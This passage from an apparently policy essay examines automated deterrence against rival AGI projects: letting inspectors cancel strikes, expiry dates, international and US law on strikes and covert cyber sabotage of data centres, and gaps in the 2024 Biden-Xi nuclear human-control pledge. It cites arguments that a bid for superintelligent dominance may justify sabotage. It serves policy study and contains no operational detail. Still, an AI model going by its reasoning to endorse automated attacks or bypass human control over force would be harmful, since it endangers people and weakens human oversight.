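Leaders might also lose their nerve during the same delay. Patell and Guest note that, in general, a powerful state could escape an automatic penalty if there is a way to stop it, but a false alarm could be disastrous if there isn't. A compromise would be to let leaders cancel the response only if independent inspectors reported that the alarm was wrong or that the project had stopped. Leaders could then correct an error without being free to back down. They would have to trust the inspectors, and the rival would have to admit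 the inspectors in time for them to report before the delay ended.

An expiry date limits how long an automatic system can go wrong. If the system switches itself off after a year, the risk of an accidental strike stops accumulating then. Leaders would also have to reconsider the system as technology changed. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will eventually undermine it.

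The drawback is that the rival can wait for the system to expire, or press leaders not to renew it. An approaching deadline can also push the threatener to act. United Nations records show that the 2015 resolution on Iran combined automatic sanctions with a ten-year limit. The European governments started the procedure less than two months before that limit, and would have lost the option if they had waited much longer.

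### Legal limits on force

International law makes it difficult to justify a strike on an AI project in advance. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think the exception also covers an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test for such cases comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. The test requires a danger that leaves "no moment for deliberation", but states would have plenty of time to deliberate about a project that takes months to become dangerous.

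Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 is a closer comparison. Israel argued that the reactor would have produced nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be. Announcing an automatic strike system could therefore break international law even if the system never fired.

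Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They concede that most people do not yet see it that way, but expect opinions to change as the danger becomes clearer. If they are right, leaders could more easily defend a decision to attack a particular project. An automatic strike would remain harder to defend, because the people who wrote the rule years earlier could not have known whether force would still be necessary when it was triggered.

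American domestic law would probably do little to stop a single strike. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking first. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and, unless Congress approves, to end hostilities within 60 days. A missile strike on a data centre would be over long before the 60-day limit. Patell and Guest note that the Trump administration considered congressional approval unnecessary for its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, though some members of Congress disagreed.

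Automation could make these laws even weaker. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with new AI weapons might meet neither condition.

Covert sabotage falls under different rules. The president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours of approving a covert action, and before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or give notice later. If software started the sabotage, lawyers would have to decide whether the president had approved it when it began or months earlier, when the system went into service.

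The military has separate authority for cyber operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a law for fiscal year 2012 affirms that the military can conduct offensive cyber operations when the president directs, subject to the law of armed conflict and the War Powers Resolution. A law for 2019 affirms that it can conduct clandestine cyber operations short of hostilities. Congress has therefore given mild sabotage a clearer legal basis than an attack that destroys a data centre.

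Congress could strengthen a threat by passing a law that authorised a strike in advance. A president who wanted to back down would then have to ignore the law or get it repealed. But a later Congress could reverse the decision, and a public debate over the law would give the rival months of notice.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz describe this as an informal agreement. They would prefer a binding treaty that included more nuclear powers and required each to put the commitment into domestic law. They accept that such a treaty would be hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, but a country that broke a formal promise would at least face greater consequences.

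The 2024 statement did not cover cyber sabotage or conventional strikes, so the United States or China could automate such an attack on the other's data centres without violating the statement. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is broader in one respect, since it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by such weapons in general. But its 2023 version excludes cyber capabilities, which are the easiest to automate.

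These gaps matter because an automatic conventional attack could start a nuclear crisis. Both presidents would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as they had promised, but one of their countries would already have been bombed automatically. Extending the promise to cover destructive attacks on AI projects would reduce that danger. A government that never intended to automate such attacks would lose nothing, while any other government would give up the extra credibility it hoped to gain from automation.
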